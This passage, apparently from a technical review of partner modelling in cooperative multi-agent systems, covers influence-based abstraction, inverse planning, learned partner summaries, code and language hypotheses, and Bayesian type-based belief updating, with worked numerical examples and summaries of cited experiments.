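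They also give a version that replaces the unknown true influence with frequencies from a test set, but it needs many samples of every possible history. A task with six steps and one yes-or-no variable to remember has 64 possible histories. Their formula requires about 193,000 samples of each one for 95% confidence that all the measured frequencies are within an L1 distance of 0.01 of the truth.

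### Whether prediction error tracks actual loss

Since the bound is too loose to predict a loss, Congeduti and colleagues used three small simulations to test whether lower prediction error goes with lower loss. At successive stages of the network's training, they put its predictions into the local model, computed the optimal policy for that model, and ran that policy in the full simulation.

In the rover problem, the rover had six steps, earned 10 for reaching the target and lost 0.5 for each failed move. The network learned from 10,000 samples. After six passes through the data, about when the network stopped improving, the rover's policy was very close to optimal. The bound would not have shown this, because with h = 6 and |R| = 10 it equals 720 times the largest error. The rover's best and worst possible totals differ by only about 13, so the bound gives no information unless that error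 is below 0.018.

The second simulation had four traffic lights. One had to minimise the number of cars waiting at its junction, and the only outside information it needed was whether cars would arrive from the east and the north. Its results tended to improve as the network's error fell, with a correlation of 0.638 for one of the two error measures. In the third simulation, two firefighters protected a row of three houses, and one modelled only the two houses it could reach. Its results also improved as the predictions became more accurate.

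These results support using prediction error as a guide during training, but they are weaker evidence than they may appear. The correlations compare early and late versions of the same kind of network, and almost any measure of quality improves between the two. They don't show that a designer choosing between two well-trained networks should pick the one with the lower error. The tasks were also only four to six steps long, and the bound grows with the square of task length.

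Another risk arises when the agent's own actions are part of the separating history, as they are for the firefighter. The network learns from an agent that acts at random, but the finished agent acts purposefully and may produce histories that were rare in the training data. The rover doesn't have this problem because its actions don't affect when plans arrive.

### When the partner changes its policy

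Influence-based abstraction assumes that the partners' policies are fixed, but a fixed policy can still respond to the agent. For example, the satellite might follow a fixed rule of always giving priority to rovers that have stopped moving. The designer can handle this by adding the rover's movements to the separating history. In principle, a fixed policy could even be a learning algorithm, because the theory allows partners to act on everything they have seen so far, but the separating history may then have to include nearly everything the agent has done.

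The method fails when the satellite's rule changes. Suppose the satellite's operators notice that the rover often crosses without a plan, and they reassign most of the rover's planning time to other rovers, so that the chance of a plan drops to 0.1 at every step. Crossing immediately would now earn the rover 6 on average, but its old predictions make it wait for up to three steps, which earns 5.46. New data would correct the probabilities. If the satellite starts to favour rovers in difficult terrain, new data may not be enough, because the chance of a plan then depends on the rover's position as well as on past plans. The designer has to add the position to the history.

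When both agents adapt, the timing of their updates matters too. Once two order-0 agents in the two-job example have picked the same job, they keep doing so if they update together, alternately earning 0 and 4. If only one updates at a time, it switches to the other job, and they earn 10 from then on. The original theory lets only one agent learn at a time, which is slow in a large team.

In *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems*, Suau, He and colleagues (2022) let all the agents learn at the same time. Each agent trains in its own small simulator, which includes a network that predicts its neighbours' influence. The researchers retrain these networks only occasionally, using data from the full simulation. With 100 traffic lights, training took less than 6 hours, compared with more than 10 days in the full simulation.

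They proved that an outdated influence can still lead to the right policy if the agent's best action beats the next best by more than twice the largest error in value that the outdated influence causes. In their experiments with 25 agents, which trained for 4 million steps, the effect of outdated predictions depended on the task. The traffic lights did worse unless the researchers retrained the prediction networks at least every million steps. In a simulated warehouse, where neighbouring robots shared some shelves, training the networks once at the start was enough. Those networks were highly inaccurate by the end, but the robots did as well as robots whose networks were retrained every 500,000 or 1 million steps. Robots whose networks were retrained every 100,000 steps did worse.

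Suau and colleagues suggest that frequent retraining makes agents adapt to bad policies that their neighbours are about to abandon, while a slightly outdated prediction gives them something stable to learn from, though they acknowledge that this needs more theoretical work. The explanation applies to training, where the agents' early mistakes are temporary. A deployed rover whose satellite has permanently changed its priorities does not benefit from old predictions.

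### Finding the points of contact

To use any of these methods, a designer has to know which outside variables affect the agent's task. Suau and colleagues argue that domain knowledge is usually enough to identify them, as in traffic, where cars enter a junction along known roads. It may not be enough when the agents share a workspace and can affect many of the same things.

*Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) estimates these connections from data. Its algorithm holds the other agents' actions fixed, varies one agent's actions at random, and measures which parts of the state change in response. It could miss an effect that needs two agents, such as lifting a heavy object, if the right combination of actions rarely occurs.

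*Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Collective Influence Estimation* (2026) estimates the combined effect of all an agent's teammates on the task, without modelling each teammate separately. In its example of three cooperating robot arms, each arm represents the influence of the other two with two variables. This keeps the model small, but it can hide which teammate caused an effect. If one arm fails, another arm may detect a change in the task but be unable to tell which partner needs help.

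*Latent Perspective-Taking via a Schrödinger Bridge in Influence-Augmented Local Models* (2026) starts from the same kind of local model but restores part of the partner model by adding perspective-taking, which means representing the situation from another agent's point of view.

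## Choosing the form of the model

An influence model can leave out the partner itself because only the partner's effects on the task matter. An agent that has to predict the partner's next move must base the prediction on something, such as a guess at the partner's goal, a learned summary of its behaviour or a written description of its routine. Each of these forms suits some partners but leads to wrong predictions about others.

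### Inferring a goal from actions

A planner starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning goes the other way. The agent sees a partner's actions and works out which goals would explain them. By Bayes' rule,

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

where ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they sum to one. To get the last term, the agent plans for each possible goal and assumes that the partner usually, but not always, chooses well:

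P(action | situation, goal) ∝ exp(β × Q)

Here Q is the value the partner can expect if it takes the action and then pursues the goal efficiently. If β is zero, the agent expects the partner to act at random. The larger β is, the more likely the agent thinks the partner is to choose the best action.

Suppose that in the two-job example the agent can watch its partner take one step before choosing, and that the partner can only step towards one job or the other. If each step costs 1, a step the wrong way costs 2 in all, because the partner has to walk back. With β = 1.3, the partner steps towards its goal with probability 0.93. The agent starts with a probability of 0.55 that the partner is going to the near job. A step towards the near job raises this to 0.94, which is above the break-even point of 0.625, so the agent now goes to the far job. With β = 0.5, the same step raises the probability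 only to 0.77, which is still above the break-even point, so the decision is the same.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Many Cooks*, used inverse planning in a method called Bayesian Delegation. Their agents chop, plate and deliver food in a simulated kitchen without communicating. Each agent keeps a probability for every allocation, meaning every way of assigning the whole team, itself included, to sub-tasks. Two agents and two sub-tasks give four allocations. In two of them the agents split up, and in the other two they share a sub-task. The agent updates the probabilities with

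P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × ∏ exp(β × Q)

where the product runs over every agent's action at every step so far, and Q measures how well that action serves the sub-task the allocation gives to that agent. The starting probabilities favour allocations that the team can finish quickly.

At each step the agent acts on the most probable allocation. If that allocation gives the partner a different sub-task, the agent plans around the partner's expected movements. If they share a sub-task, the agent plans as though it controlled both agents, then carries out its own part. When it updates its estimate of the allocation, it ignores its private knowledge of what it was trying to do and uses only the actions that everyone saw. This should help the agents settle on the same allocation.

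Wu and colleagues compared the method with four simpler agents on nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. In this comparison, every agent worked with copies of itself.

| Agent | Steps, team of two | Steps, team of three | Sub-tasks completed, team of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 98% |
| Same starting beliefs, no updating | 37.6 | 41.3 | 95% |
| Updating from uniform beliefs | 50.4 | 56.8 | 94% |
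| Never shares a sub-task | 71.6 | 67.2 | 61% |
| Ignores its partners | 71.1 | 75.9 | 57% |

Updating beliefs from partners' actions saved only about two steps in a team of two and seven in a team of three, while sensible starting beliefs saved 15 and 22. Much of the method's success in these kitchens therefore came from a good initial guess about how to divide the work, though updating mattered more as the team grew. The two weakest agents could not represent joint work, so they failed in a kitchen where agents had to pass food across a counter that separated them.

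Bayesian Delegation also worked with unfamiliar partners. Three of the four simpler agents did better when paired with it than with another agent of their own type. However, all of these partners chose from the same list of sub-tasks that Bayesian Delegation uses to form its hypotheses, so those hypotheses were always close to the truth.

In another experiment, 60 people watched short scenes of two agents cooking and judged which sub-task each agent was doing. Their judgments matched Bayesian Delegation's beliefs better than those of the simpler agents. Nobody cooked with the agents, so the experiment supports the method as a model of how people read intentions but doesn't show that it cooperates well with people.

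Inverse planning requires a list of goals and a planner that can evaluate them quickly, and it leaves out habit. If a partner walks to the far job out of routine, the agent concludes that the partner wants that job, and may wrongly predict that the partner will stop going there once the job becomes pointless. Wu and colleagues report another failure, in which an agent that has passed a lettuce across the counter can't tell that its part of the joint sub-task is over, so it doesn't look ahead to the next sub-task.

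### Inferring no more than the decision needs

An inverse planner can infer a partner's beliefs as well as its goals, but each extra unknown multiplies the number of explanations to consider. In *Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Pöppel and Kopp (2018) argue for "satisficing mentalizing", inferring mental states only as far as the current purpose requires.

The study collected 687 recordings of people finding their way through mazes. Some people could see the whole maze and their exit. Others could see the maze but not which of four exits was theirs, and a third group could see their exit but only the nearest three blocks of the maze. The full model inferred which exit the person wanted, whether they knew where it was, and whether they knew the layout. Three simpler models assumed the person had one or both kinds of knowledge.

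The switching method starts with the simplest model, which assumes the person knows everything. After each move it adds the surprise, −log P(action), to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the method compares the three simpler models, switches to the one with the lowest total surprise, and raises the threshold by half. The table shows the average total surprise per maze, where lower is better, and the computing time per action relative to the simplest model.

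| Model | Person knows everything | Exit unknown | Layout unknown | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 29.1 | 48.9 | 53.1 | 553 |
| Simplest | 13.8 | 75.4 | 54.6 | 1 |
| Switching | 13.1 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 26 |

The full model's extra inference made its predictions slower, and also worse for people who knew everything, probably because it spread its probability over explanations that didn't apply to them. The slowness made little practical difference in these mazes, because the full model needed about 42 milliseconds per action, while people took about 590. Speed would matter more in a task with many more goals and beliefs.

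The method can also switch models late. One person inspected the wrong exit and turned away at the 34th move, which someone who knew the right exit would not have done. But the models that assumed this knowledge had lower total surprise than the correct model until the 64th move, so an agent using the method to work with that person would have kept a wrong model for another 30 moves.

For a team, surprise is also an imperfect guide to when more inference is worthwhile. Suppose an agent mistakes a short-hauler, who goes near with probability 0.7, for a nearest-first partner. Its total surprise passes 20, the threshold Pöppel and Kopp used, after about 26 rounds. The agent then compares its models but gains nothing, because it should go far with either partner. It could avoid this by first checking whether any of the other models would change its choice.

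### Learning a summary of the partner

Inverse planning depends on assumptions about which goals partners have and how well they pursue them. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) had a neural network, ToMnet, learn such regularities from the behaviour of many agents in order to predict what new ones will do. One part of the network converts each of an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists together to summarise the agent's character. A second part summarises the current episode so far, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next.

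In the simplest experiment, each agent had fixed probabilities of moving in each direction. ToMnet's predictions were close to Bayes-optimal, even after one or a few observations. They were worse for agents from a population it had not trained on, because ToMnet had learned what to expect of a typical agent in its training population as well as how to interpret evidence.

A later experiment used blind agents, sighted agents without memory and sighted agents with memory. ToMnet predicted the behaviour of 120 agents that weren't in its training data. It also sorted the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, left-wall followers and right-wall followers.

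ToMnet could also predict the behavior of agents with false beliefs. The researchers swapped objects while an agent was too far away to notice. Although ToMnet's input included the swap, it correctly predicted that the agent would head for the object's old location. It somewhat overestimated how much distant changes would affect an agent. The results were similar when ToMnet was trained without swaps.

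These experiments used small grids, and ToMnet could see everything and never had to act. The results therefore show how well it predicts, but not how much a team would gain. ToMnet's character summary also loses the order of the episodes because it adds them up. If each round of the two-job example is an episode, a partner that alternates between near and far for ten rounds gets the same summary as one that goes near five times and then far five times. The first partner will go near next, but the second has probably switched to going far.

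*ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model agents to summarise a partner's likely reasoning instead of its past behaviour. During training, two copies of the same model play together. The researchers record the partner's internal state at ten points in its written reasoning, which gives ten vectors (lists of numbers), then train the agent to produce matching vectors from its own view of the game. This training does not use the game's score. In later games, the agent produces ten vectors before each decision, then reasons and acts with them in its context.

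In Overcooked, ToM2Vec raised the average score over three kitchens from 94.7 to 106.7. Prompting the agent to think about its partner gave 96.4, and training it to describe the partner's reasoning in words gave 97.6. An agent that was given the partner's actual intention and next action scored 117.7, so ToM2Vec achieved about half the gain that came from knowing both. It also helped with partners built on models it had not been trained with, raising the average from 167 to 185 with GPT-5.4 and from 81 to 89 with Gemma-4. In a negotiation game, the rate of successful deals rose from 62% to 71%, but 100 games were too few to rule out chance.

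Sivakumaran and colleagues suggest that words commit an agent to one account of its partner, while vectors can keep several possibilities open. The version trained with words performed poorly, which supports this. But the two versions also learned from different material, since one had to reproduce a written summary and the other a set of internal states.

The vectors added 1.15 seconds to decisions that already took 11.5 seconds. The method needs access to a partner's reasoning during training, and that partner has to run on the same base model as the agent. People can't read the vectors directly. When the researchers asked the agent to choose its partner's next action from six options, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for the untrained model.

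### Partner models that emerge from training for reward

A neural network can also develop a partner model when its designer trains it only to earn reward. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, to play the cooking game Overcooked with partners that differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agent could tell its partner which of these two tasks to do. It was rewarded for the soups the team delivered and, early in training, for intermediate steps.

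To look for a partner model in the agent's memory, the researchers trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict the partner's speed from that memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent spent time with its partner. When the researchers plotted the memory states in two dimensions, states from similar partners tended to lie close together.

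The pattern was clearest when the agent had trained with varied partners and could assign their work. The probes were less accurate for an agent that had trained with only one partner, and least accurate for one that had met varied partners but couldn't influence what they did. This fits the idea of model loss, because knowing that a partner is slow at serving is more useful to an agent that can give it another job.

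A probe shows that the memory contains information about the partner, but not that the agent uses it. Even the agent that had trained with one partner had some information about partners' speeds in its memory, perhaps because a fast partner changes what the agent sees, for example by filling pots sooner. The agent's behaviour is better evidence that it uses the information. It tended to give each partner the job it was faster at. When the researchers replaced a partner halfway through an episode with one of opposite strengths, soup production fell and then recovered as the agent changed the partner's job.

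Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained "blind" agents, which saw only their own square and what they were carrying. With new partners, these agents delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for blind agents that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. They conclude that the blind agents modelled their partners. The higher score is weaker evidence of this than a probe would be, since an agent could also score higher by learning habits that work with both reliable and unreliable partners.

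With this approach, the designer doesn't have to build a partner model, but the agent needs a lot of practice, here 15 million steps. The designer also has little control over what the agent learns to distinguish. An agent that trains where it can't assign work may know little about its partners' strengths when it later has to assign work. All the experiments used one game, so the conditions that matter may differ elsewhere.

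### Hypotheses in words and code

A language model can write down its hypotheses about a partner, and an agent can then test them. In *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), a language model proposes descriptions of another agent's strategy or competence and uses each one to predict what that agent will do. A result of 1 for a correct prediction or −1 for a wrong one changes the hypothesis's score:

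new score = old score + 0.3 × (result − old score)

Once a hypothesis's score reaches 0.7, the agent relies on that hypothesis until the score falls below 0.7. If no hypothesis qualifies, the agent uses the newest one. A hypothesis that starts at zero needs four correct predictions in a row to qualify, which bring its score to 0.76. One mistake then lowers its score to 0.23.

This rule works poorly with partners who are slightly unpredictable. In the two-job example, the hypothesis "this partner goes far" is right about a zone keeper four times in five, so its score averages 0.6. The agent will keep abandoning a good hypothesis and generating new ones. A designer who expects such partners could lower the threshold, or score each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what happened.

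Cross and colleagues tested the method in a cooking game with a divided kitchen. With a skilled partner, the agent using it scored 628, compared with 403 for an otherwise identical agent without the hypotheses. With a semi-skilled partner, the scores were 499 and 456, a difference well within the noise of five episodes each. With an unhelpful partner, they were 427 and 293, but another agent without a partner model scored 398. The hypotheses seem to have helped most when the partner could contribute.

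They were also expensive. In a competitive game, 1,000 steps cost about $10 with GPT-4, compared with $4 without the hypotheses. Each use of the module took up to eight calls to the language model, or two once a hypothesis had qualified. The designer also had to explain the game's rules in the prompts.

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, used short Python programs as hypotheses. Their method, ROTE, asks a language model for programs that would produce the behaviour seen so far, then weights each program with Bayes' rule:

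P(program | history) ∝ P(program) × ∏ P(action | observation, program)

Each program assigns probability 1 − ε to the one action it predicts and divides the small remainder, ε, among the other actions. This way, one unexpected move doesn't rule out a good program.

Code can describe partners that a fixed list of types misses. A two-line program can describe the strictly alternating partner, which an agent that knew only the two original types mistook for a zone keeper. With ε = 0.1, ten rounds of alternation are over 3,000 times as probable under that program as under the zone-keeper type. An agent that initially considered the program a hundred times less likely than the zone-keeper type would still strongly prefer the program after those ten rounds.

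Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on programmed agents and people moving through a grid with six possible actions. When predicting several steps ahead, ROTE was right 52% of the time for the programmed agents, compared with 34% for a language model that predicted directly and 20% for an inverse planner built on a language model. For people, the figures were 33%, 18% and 16%. These results are less decisive than they look because the people were acting out routines the researchers had assigned, which favours a method that looks for routines. The inverse planner also scored zero with two of the three language models tested, so its low figures may reflect those models more than inverse planning.

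ROTE predicted a person's next action about as accurately as human observers did. It did better than they did on some repetitive routines but worse on tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. In a household simulator, its predictions were much worse when the programs had to use a fixed set of states than when the language model could write the programs freely. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better. They measured only prediction, so it is unclear how much ROTE would help a team.

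### Matching the form to the circumstances

If a designer can list the few ways partners are likely to behave, the agent can simply update its belief over those types. Otherwise, the choice depends largely on the available data. A household robot may have watched its owner for only a few minutes. Inverse planning can work with so little evidence because it uses a planner to predict how the owner would pursue each possible goal, provided that the owner has recognisable goals and pursues them sensibly. When the designer can't list the goals, a language model can suggest hypotheses, and ROTE worked from as few as 20 observed steps. Learned summaries and recurrent networks also adapt quickly to a new partner, but they must first be trained with many partners, which the new one should resemble. They would suit a warehouse company with records of thousands of shifts, for example.

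Some forms of model grow much faster than others as partners are added. Bayesian Delegation considers every allocation of the whole team, so four sub-tasks give 16 allocations for two agents, 64 for three and over a million for ten. Hypothetical Minds keeps a separate list for each partner, so its computation grows in proportion to the team. However, separate lists can miss agreements between partners, such as two colleagues who always split the jobs. A recurrent network has a memory of fixed size, though Mon-Williams and colleagues tested theirs with only one partner at a time.

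A model expressed as goals, words or code is clearly easier for someone to check or correct. A supervisor who reads that a partner "takes the nearest job" can point out that the partner's battery was low that day. Learned summaries need extra work to interpret. For example, Rabinowitz and colleagues could see little structure in ToMnet's eight-number summaries until they limited how much information the summaries could carry.

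The time each decision takes can rule out a form that would otherwise fit. ToM2Vec adds only a tenth to the time an agent takes to decide, but the total of 12.6 seconds is too long for a robot that has to catch a falling plate. A trained recurrent network adds almost no time per decision. ROTE is slow to make its first prediction but fast after that, because it can rerun the same program without calling the language model, so it suits a partner who keeps to a routine.

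A designer can also combine forms. A short program could predict a nearest-first partner with little compute for most of the day. The agent could use inverse planning only in rounds when the partner breaks its pattern and the estimated probability that it goes near is close enough to 0.625 that a better estimate might change the agent's choice.

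## Updating the model from the partner's actions

A list of hypotheses helps only if the agent can work out which of them describes its partner. Usually, the agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis, updates the probabilities after each of the partner's actions, and uses them to plan.

### The type-based method

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, wrote this approach, the type-based method, as an algorithm called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). It combines John Harsanyi's use of types to describe unknown players with Richard Bellman's method of planning over many steps. The designer supplies the types, each of which can be any program that reads the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each of the partner's actions. The agent then works in four steps:

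1. It gives each type a prior, P(type), which is its probability before the partner has done anything.
2. It computes each type's likelihood, L(history | type), which measures how well the type predicted what the partner did. The standard version multiplies together the probabilities that the type gave to the partner's actions.
3. It multiplies each prior by the likelihood and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior, P(type | history), which is the agent's new belief.
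4. It computes the expected payoff of each of its own actions and takes the best one.

The expected payoff is

E(action) = Σ P(type | history) × Σ P(partner's action | history, type) × Q

where the first sum runs over types and the second over the partner's possible actions. Q is the immediate reward for the two actions together, plus the most the agent can expect to earn from then on.

In the two-job example, suppose the agent learns after each round which job its partner took. It starts with even odds on the two types and goes near. If the partner also goes near, the agent multiplies each type's prior of 0.5 by that type's probability of going near, which is 0.9 for nearest-first and 0.2 for the zone keeper. The results are 0.45 and 0.10, so its belief in "nearest-first" rises to 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. A second near choice raises it to 0.95. The agent should go far whenever this belief is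 above 0.61, so one near choice is enough to change its action. A far choice is stronger evidence than a near one, because a zone keeper is eight times as likely as a nearest-first partner to go far, while a nearest-first partner is only 4.5 times as likely as a zone keeper to go near. After one near choice and one far choice, the belief in "nearest-first" is 0.36.

Since the fourth step also predicts how the agent's beliefs will change, the agent can account for the value of an action that reveals the partner's type, and in principle needs no separate rule for exploring. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead, so practical versions stop after a few steps or sample possible futures. *RecBayes* (2025) describes a version for agents that can't see their partners' actions. Each hypothesis covers both a team's behaviour and its task, and the agent updates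 its belief from its own actions and observations.

The second step needs probabilities, but many partner models only produce a single best action. Ito, Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Posterior Probabilities of Mental Models*, looked at ways to derive probabilities from such models. Their slides, *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities of Mental Models*, use the classroom bully example again. Suppose a strict teacher values punishing the bully at 0.75, and her three other options at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Dividing 0.75 by the sum of the values gives a 0.35 probability that she will punish the bully. Ranking the options from 4 to 1 and dividing the top rank by the sum of the ranks gives 0.40, and using exponentials of the ranks gives 0.64.

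The choice of rule affects what the bully can learn. In another example, doing nothing is a lax teacher's best option and a strict teacher's second best, but dividing each option's value by the total gives doing nothing a probability of 0.33 for both. The bully therefore can't tell them apart, however often the teacher does nothing. Ranking avoids this and usually converges faster, but it treats options valued at 0.89 and 0.86 as if they were far apart. The exponential rule used in inverse planning works with the values themselves, so it gives options with similar values similar probabilities while still favouring the best one.

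### When the beliefs become correct

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, proved that an agent using the standard likelihood, which they call the product posterior, eventually predicts its partner correctly. For any small margin ε, the agent's probability for every possible continuation of the game eventually stays within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true one. The theorem extends a 1993 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. It assumes that the partner keeps one type throughout, that this type is on the agent's list, and that the agent gave every type on the list a prior above zero.

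The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes. It is quick in the two-job example, where each round multiplies the odds on the true type, on average, by about 3.1 if the partner is nearest-first and by about 3.9 if it is a zone keeper.

An agent can predict its partner correctly without knowing the partner's type. In one of the paper's examples, a partner cooperates as long as the agent does. Each time the agent fails to cooperate, the partner may stop cooperating forever, with probability 0.1 if it is one type and 0.5 if it is the other. An agent that always cooperates predicts this partner perfectly but never learns its type. This matters only when the agent has a good reason to withhold cooperation once and needs to know how risky that would be.

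The assumption about the list matters more. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) discusses a similar theorem by Joseph Doob, in which beliefs converge on the truth except in cases to which the learner gave zero probability. It warns about this exception because a learner who starts out certain of one wrong answer satisfies the theorem and never learns anything.

### Partners who change type

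The product posterior works badly when the partner changes type. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a partner that is randomly assigned one of two types at every step, one that always takes action A and one that always takes action B. Once the partner has taken both actions, each type's probability for one of those actions is zero. Both products are then zero and stay zero, so the agent has no belief about the partner's type to plan with.

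If every type gives some probability to every action, the products never reach zero, but the agent can still be very slow to notice a change. Suppose a partner has been nearest-first for 100 rounds and then becomes a zone keeper. The agent has so much evidence for "nearest-first" that it takes about 84 more rounds to start going near, losing an average of 6.8 per round until then.

The sum posterior adds the probabilities instead of multiplying them:

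L(history | type) = Σ P(action | history so far, type)

One failed prediction then leaves a type's total unchanged instead of reducing it to zero. With the partner that switches randomly between A and B, the totals grow in proportion to how often it has each type, so the belief converges to the correct value of one half for each type.

However, the sum posterior can converge to the wrong belief even when the partner never changes. Suppose the partner always takes action A, and the agent considers two types, one that always picks A and one that picks A or B with equal probability. Every round adds 1 to the first type's total and 0.5 to the second's. The belief settles at 2/3 and 1/3, whereas the product posterior would have converged to the correct values of 1 and 0. Albrecht and colleagues proved that the sum posterior converges to the truth if, in the long run, the types never choose the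 same action and never act randomly. They argue that designers should avoid lists of similar types anyway, since such types waste computation.

The types in the two-job example overlap and act randomly, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The sum posterior settles at 0.76 on the true type with a nearest-first partner and at 0.72 with a zone keeper. Both beliefs are very inaccurate, but they lead to the right job, so the model loss is zero.

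The plain sum is also slow, taking about 53 rounds to react to the partner that changes after 100 rounds. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore give recent actions more weight. With the weights from their simulations, which fall to zero for actions more than ten steps old, the agent would react after about three rounds. These weights can also cause false alarms. If a nearest-first partner happens to go far at least three times in ten rounds, the agent can choose the wrong job, but this affects fewer than 7% of rounds, so the agent loses less than 0.31 a round on average.

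The weighted sum was tested in level-based foraging, a simulation in which players gather food on a grid and some items take several players to lift. When the partner switched between four known types every 10 to 20 steps, the weighted sum did significantly better than the product posterior, whether the product used the whole history or only the last nine actions. It did as well as an agent that always knew the partner's current type.

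Another remedy is to keep the product but allow for switching explicitly. If b is the belief in "nearest-first" and h is the chance that the partner switches between rounds, then before each new observation the agent replaces b with

(1 − h) × b + h × (1 − b)

With h = 0.05, the agent never starts a round more than 95% sure of either type. Two far choices in a row are enough to make it return to the near job, no matter how many near choices came before. The designer has to estimate h, and a value that is too high makes the agent too quick to revise its belief about the partner.

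*Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a robot shares a workspace with a partner that may switch type once at an unknown time. It trains a network to estimate the partner's type, the probability that the switch is happening now, and the partner's next action. In Tisnikar and colleagues' simulated household, a robot that infers its partner's capabilities also recovered when the researchers changed those capabilities after five tasks.

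An agent with several partners can model each one well and still miss how their behavior is related. Suppose two partners swap two roles at random but never have the same role. An agent that keeps a separate sum posterior for each partner will give probability 0.25 to each of the four combinations, two of which never occur. Albrecht and colleagues' correlated posterior avoids this by assigning probabilities to combinations of types. It needs much more storage, however. For five partners with ten possible types each, it stores 100,000 probabilities, compared with 50 for separate posteriors.

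### How much the starting beliefs matter

The prior might seem unimportant if beliefs converge on the truth. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* gives a result by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins that supports this view. Two observers who see the same evidence and agree about what is possible eventually make almost identical predictions about the future, whatever their priors.

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, found that priors can nevertheless have a lasting effect on payoffs. They ran HBA in 78 repeated two-player games with two actions per player, comparing ten ways of setting the prior. The agent had ten candidate types, which always included the partner's true type. It often identified the true type within 3 to 5 rounds, and usually in under 20, but some payoff differences persisted long after that.

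Different priors over the partner's type can lead the agent to act differently in the first few rounds, and a partner that adapts to those actions may settle into a different pattern of play. An agent that plans far enough ahead can sometimes steer the partner back to a better pattern. But planning only slightly further ahead can increase the prior's effect, because the agent starts to see differences between the types and acts on its prior sooner.

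Concentrating the prior on a random half of the types made no consistent difference compared with treating all types as equally likely. A prior that favoured the types with which the agent could earn most consistently raised the agent's payoff, even though it had no influence on the partner's actual type. A prior that favoured the types with which the partner would earn most raised the partner's payoff and the combined payoff. These two priors are the same in a team with a shared reward. The researchers suggest that such a prior works as a kind of optimism, because the agent starts by playing as if a good outcome were available and sometimes brings it about.

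Another method from Albrecht and colleagues chooses the prior that minimizes the largest expected model loss. In the two-job example, if the agent plans for a nearest-first partner with probability q, its expected loss is 4.4 × (1 − q) with a nearest-first partner and 6.8 × q with a zone keeper. The larger of these losses is smallest when the two are equal, at q = 0.39. This calculation assumes that the agent picks one type at random and plans for it, but HBA plans for all types at once. Albrecht and colleagues therefore caution that the resulting bound on the loss may not hold.

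These experiments probably overstate how much priors matter in simple teamwork. The players disagreed about the best outcome in 57 of the 78 games, though the effect also appeared in the other 21. More importantly, the partners reacted to what the agent did. The two types in the two-job example don't react to the agent, so a bad prior there causes only a short delay. Even if the agent gives "nearest-first" a starting probability of 1%, four near choices in a row are enough to send it to the far job.

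### Confidence in a wrong model

All of the guarantees above assume that the partner's true type is on the list. When it isn't, the agent can grow confident in a wrong type, as it does with the strictly alternating partner. The table shows the first rounds for an agent that starts with even odds and uses the product posterior.

| Round | Belief in "zone keeper" | Agent | Partner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
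| 1 | 0.50 | near | near | 4 |
| 2 | 0.18 | far | far | 0 |
| 3 | 0.64 | near | near | 4 |
| 4 | 0.28 | far | far | 0 |
| 5 | 0.76 | near | near | 4 |
| 6 | 0.41 | near | far | 10 |

In each of the first five rounds, the agent updates its model and then goes to the job its partner is about to take. After that, it always goes to the near job. Each near-far pair of partner actions multiplies the odds on "zone keeper" by (0.2 × 0.8)/(0.9 × 0.1), or about 1.78, so after 20 rounds the agent is 99.7% sure. It expects to earn 8.8 a round but earns only 7 of a possible 10. Its total over the 20 rounds is 120. If it had kept its initial even odds, it would have gone to the near job every time and earned 140.

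The growing confidence is a general feature of Bayesian updating. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that when the truth is not among the hypotheses, belief concentrates on those closest to it in Kullback-Leibler divergence. This measures how much more surprising events are, on average, under a hypothesis than under the truth:

D = Σ P(action | truth) × ln [P(action | truth) / P(action | hypothesis)]

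The alternating partner's average divergence per round is 1.20 from "nearest-first" and 0.92 from "zone keeper". Both describe the partner poorly, but the small difference between them accumulates over the rounds.

The closest hypothesis in this sense isn't always the most useful. A partner that goes near with probability 0.6 is slightly closer to "nearest-first", so the agent eventually becomes certain of that type and goes far, which loses 0.4 a round. If it had believed its partner was the zone keeper, it would have chosen the right job. Here more evidence makes the agent's decisions worse, though the loss is small.

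The agent's own actions can also help keep a wrong belief in place. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to learners whose actions affect what they observe, so the best-fitting hypothesis depends on the learner's past actions. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe the stable outcome when several such learners interact. Each learner acts optimally given its belief, and that belief fits the results of their joint behaviour at least as well as any other it considers possible, so all the learners can be wrong and still have no reason to change.

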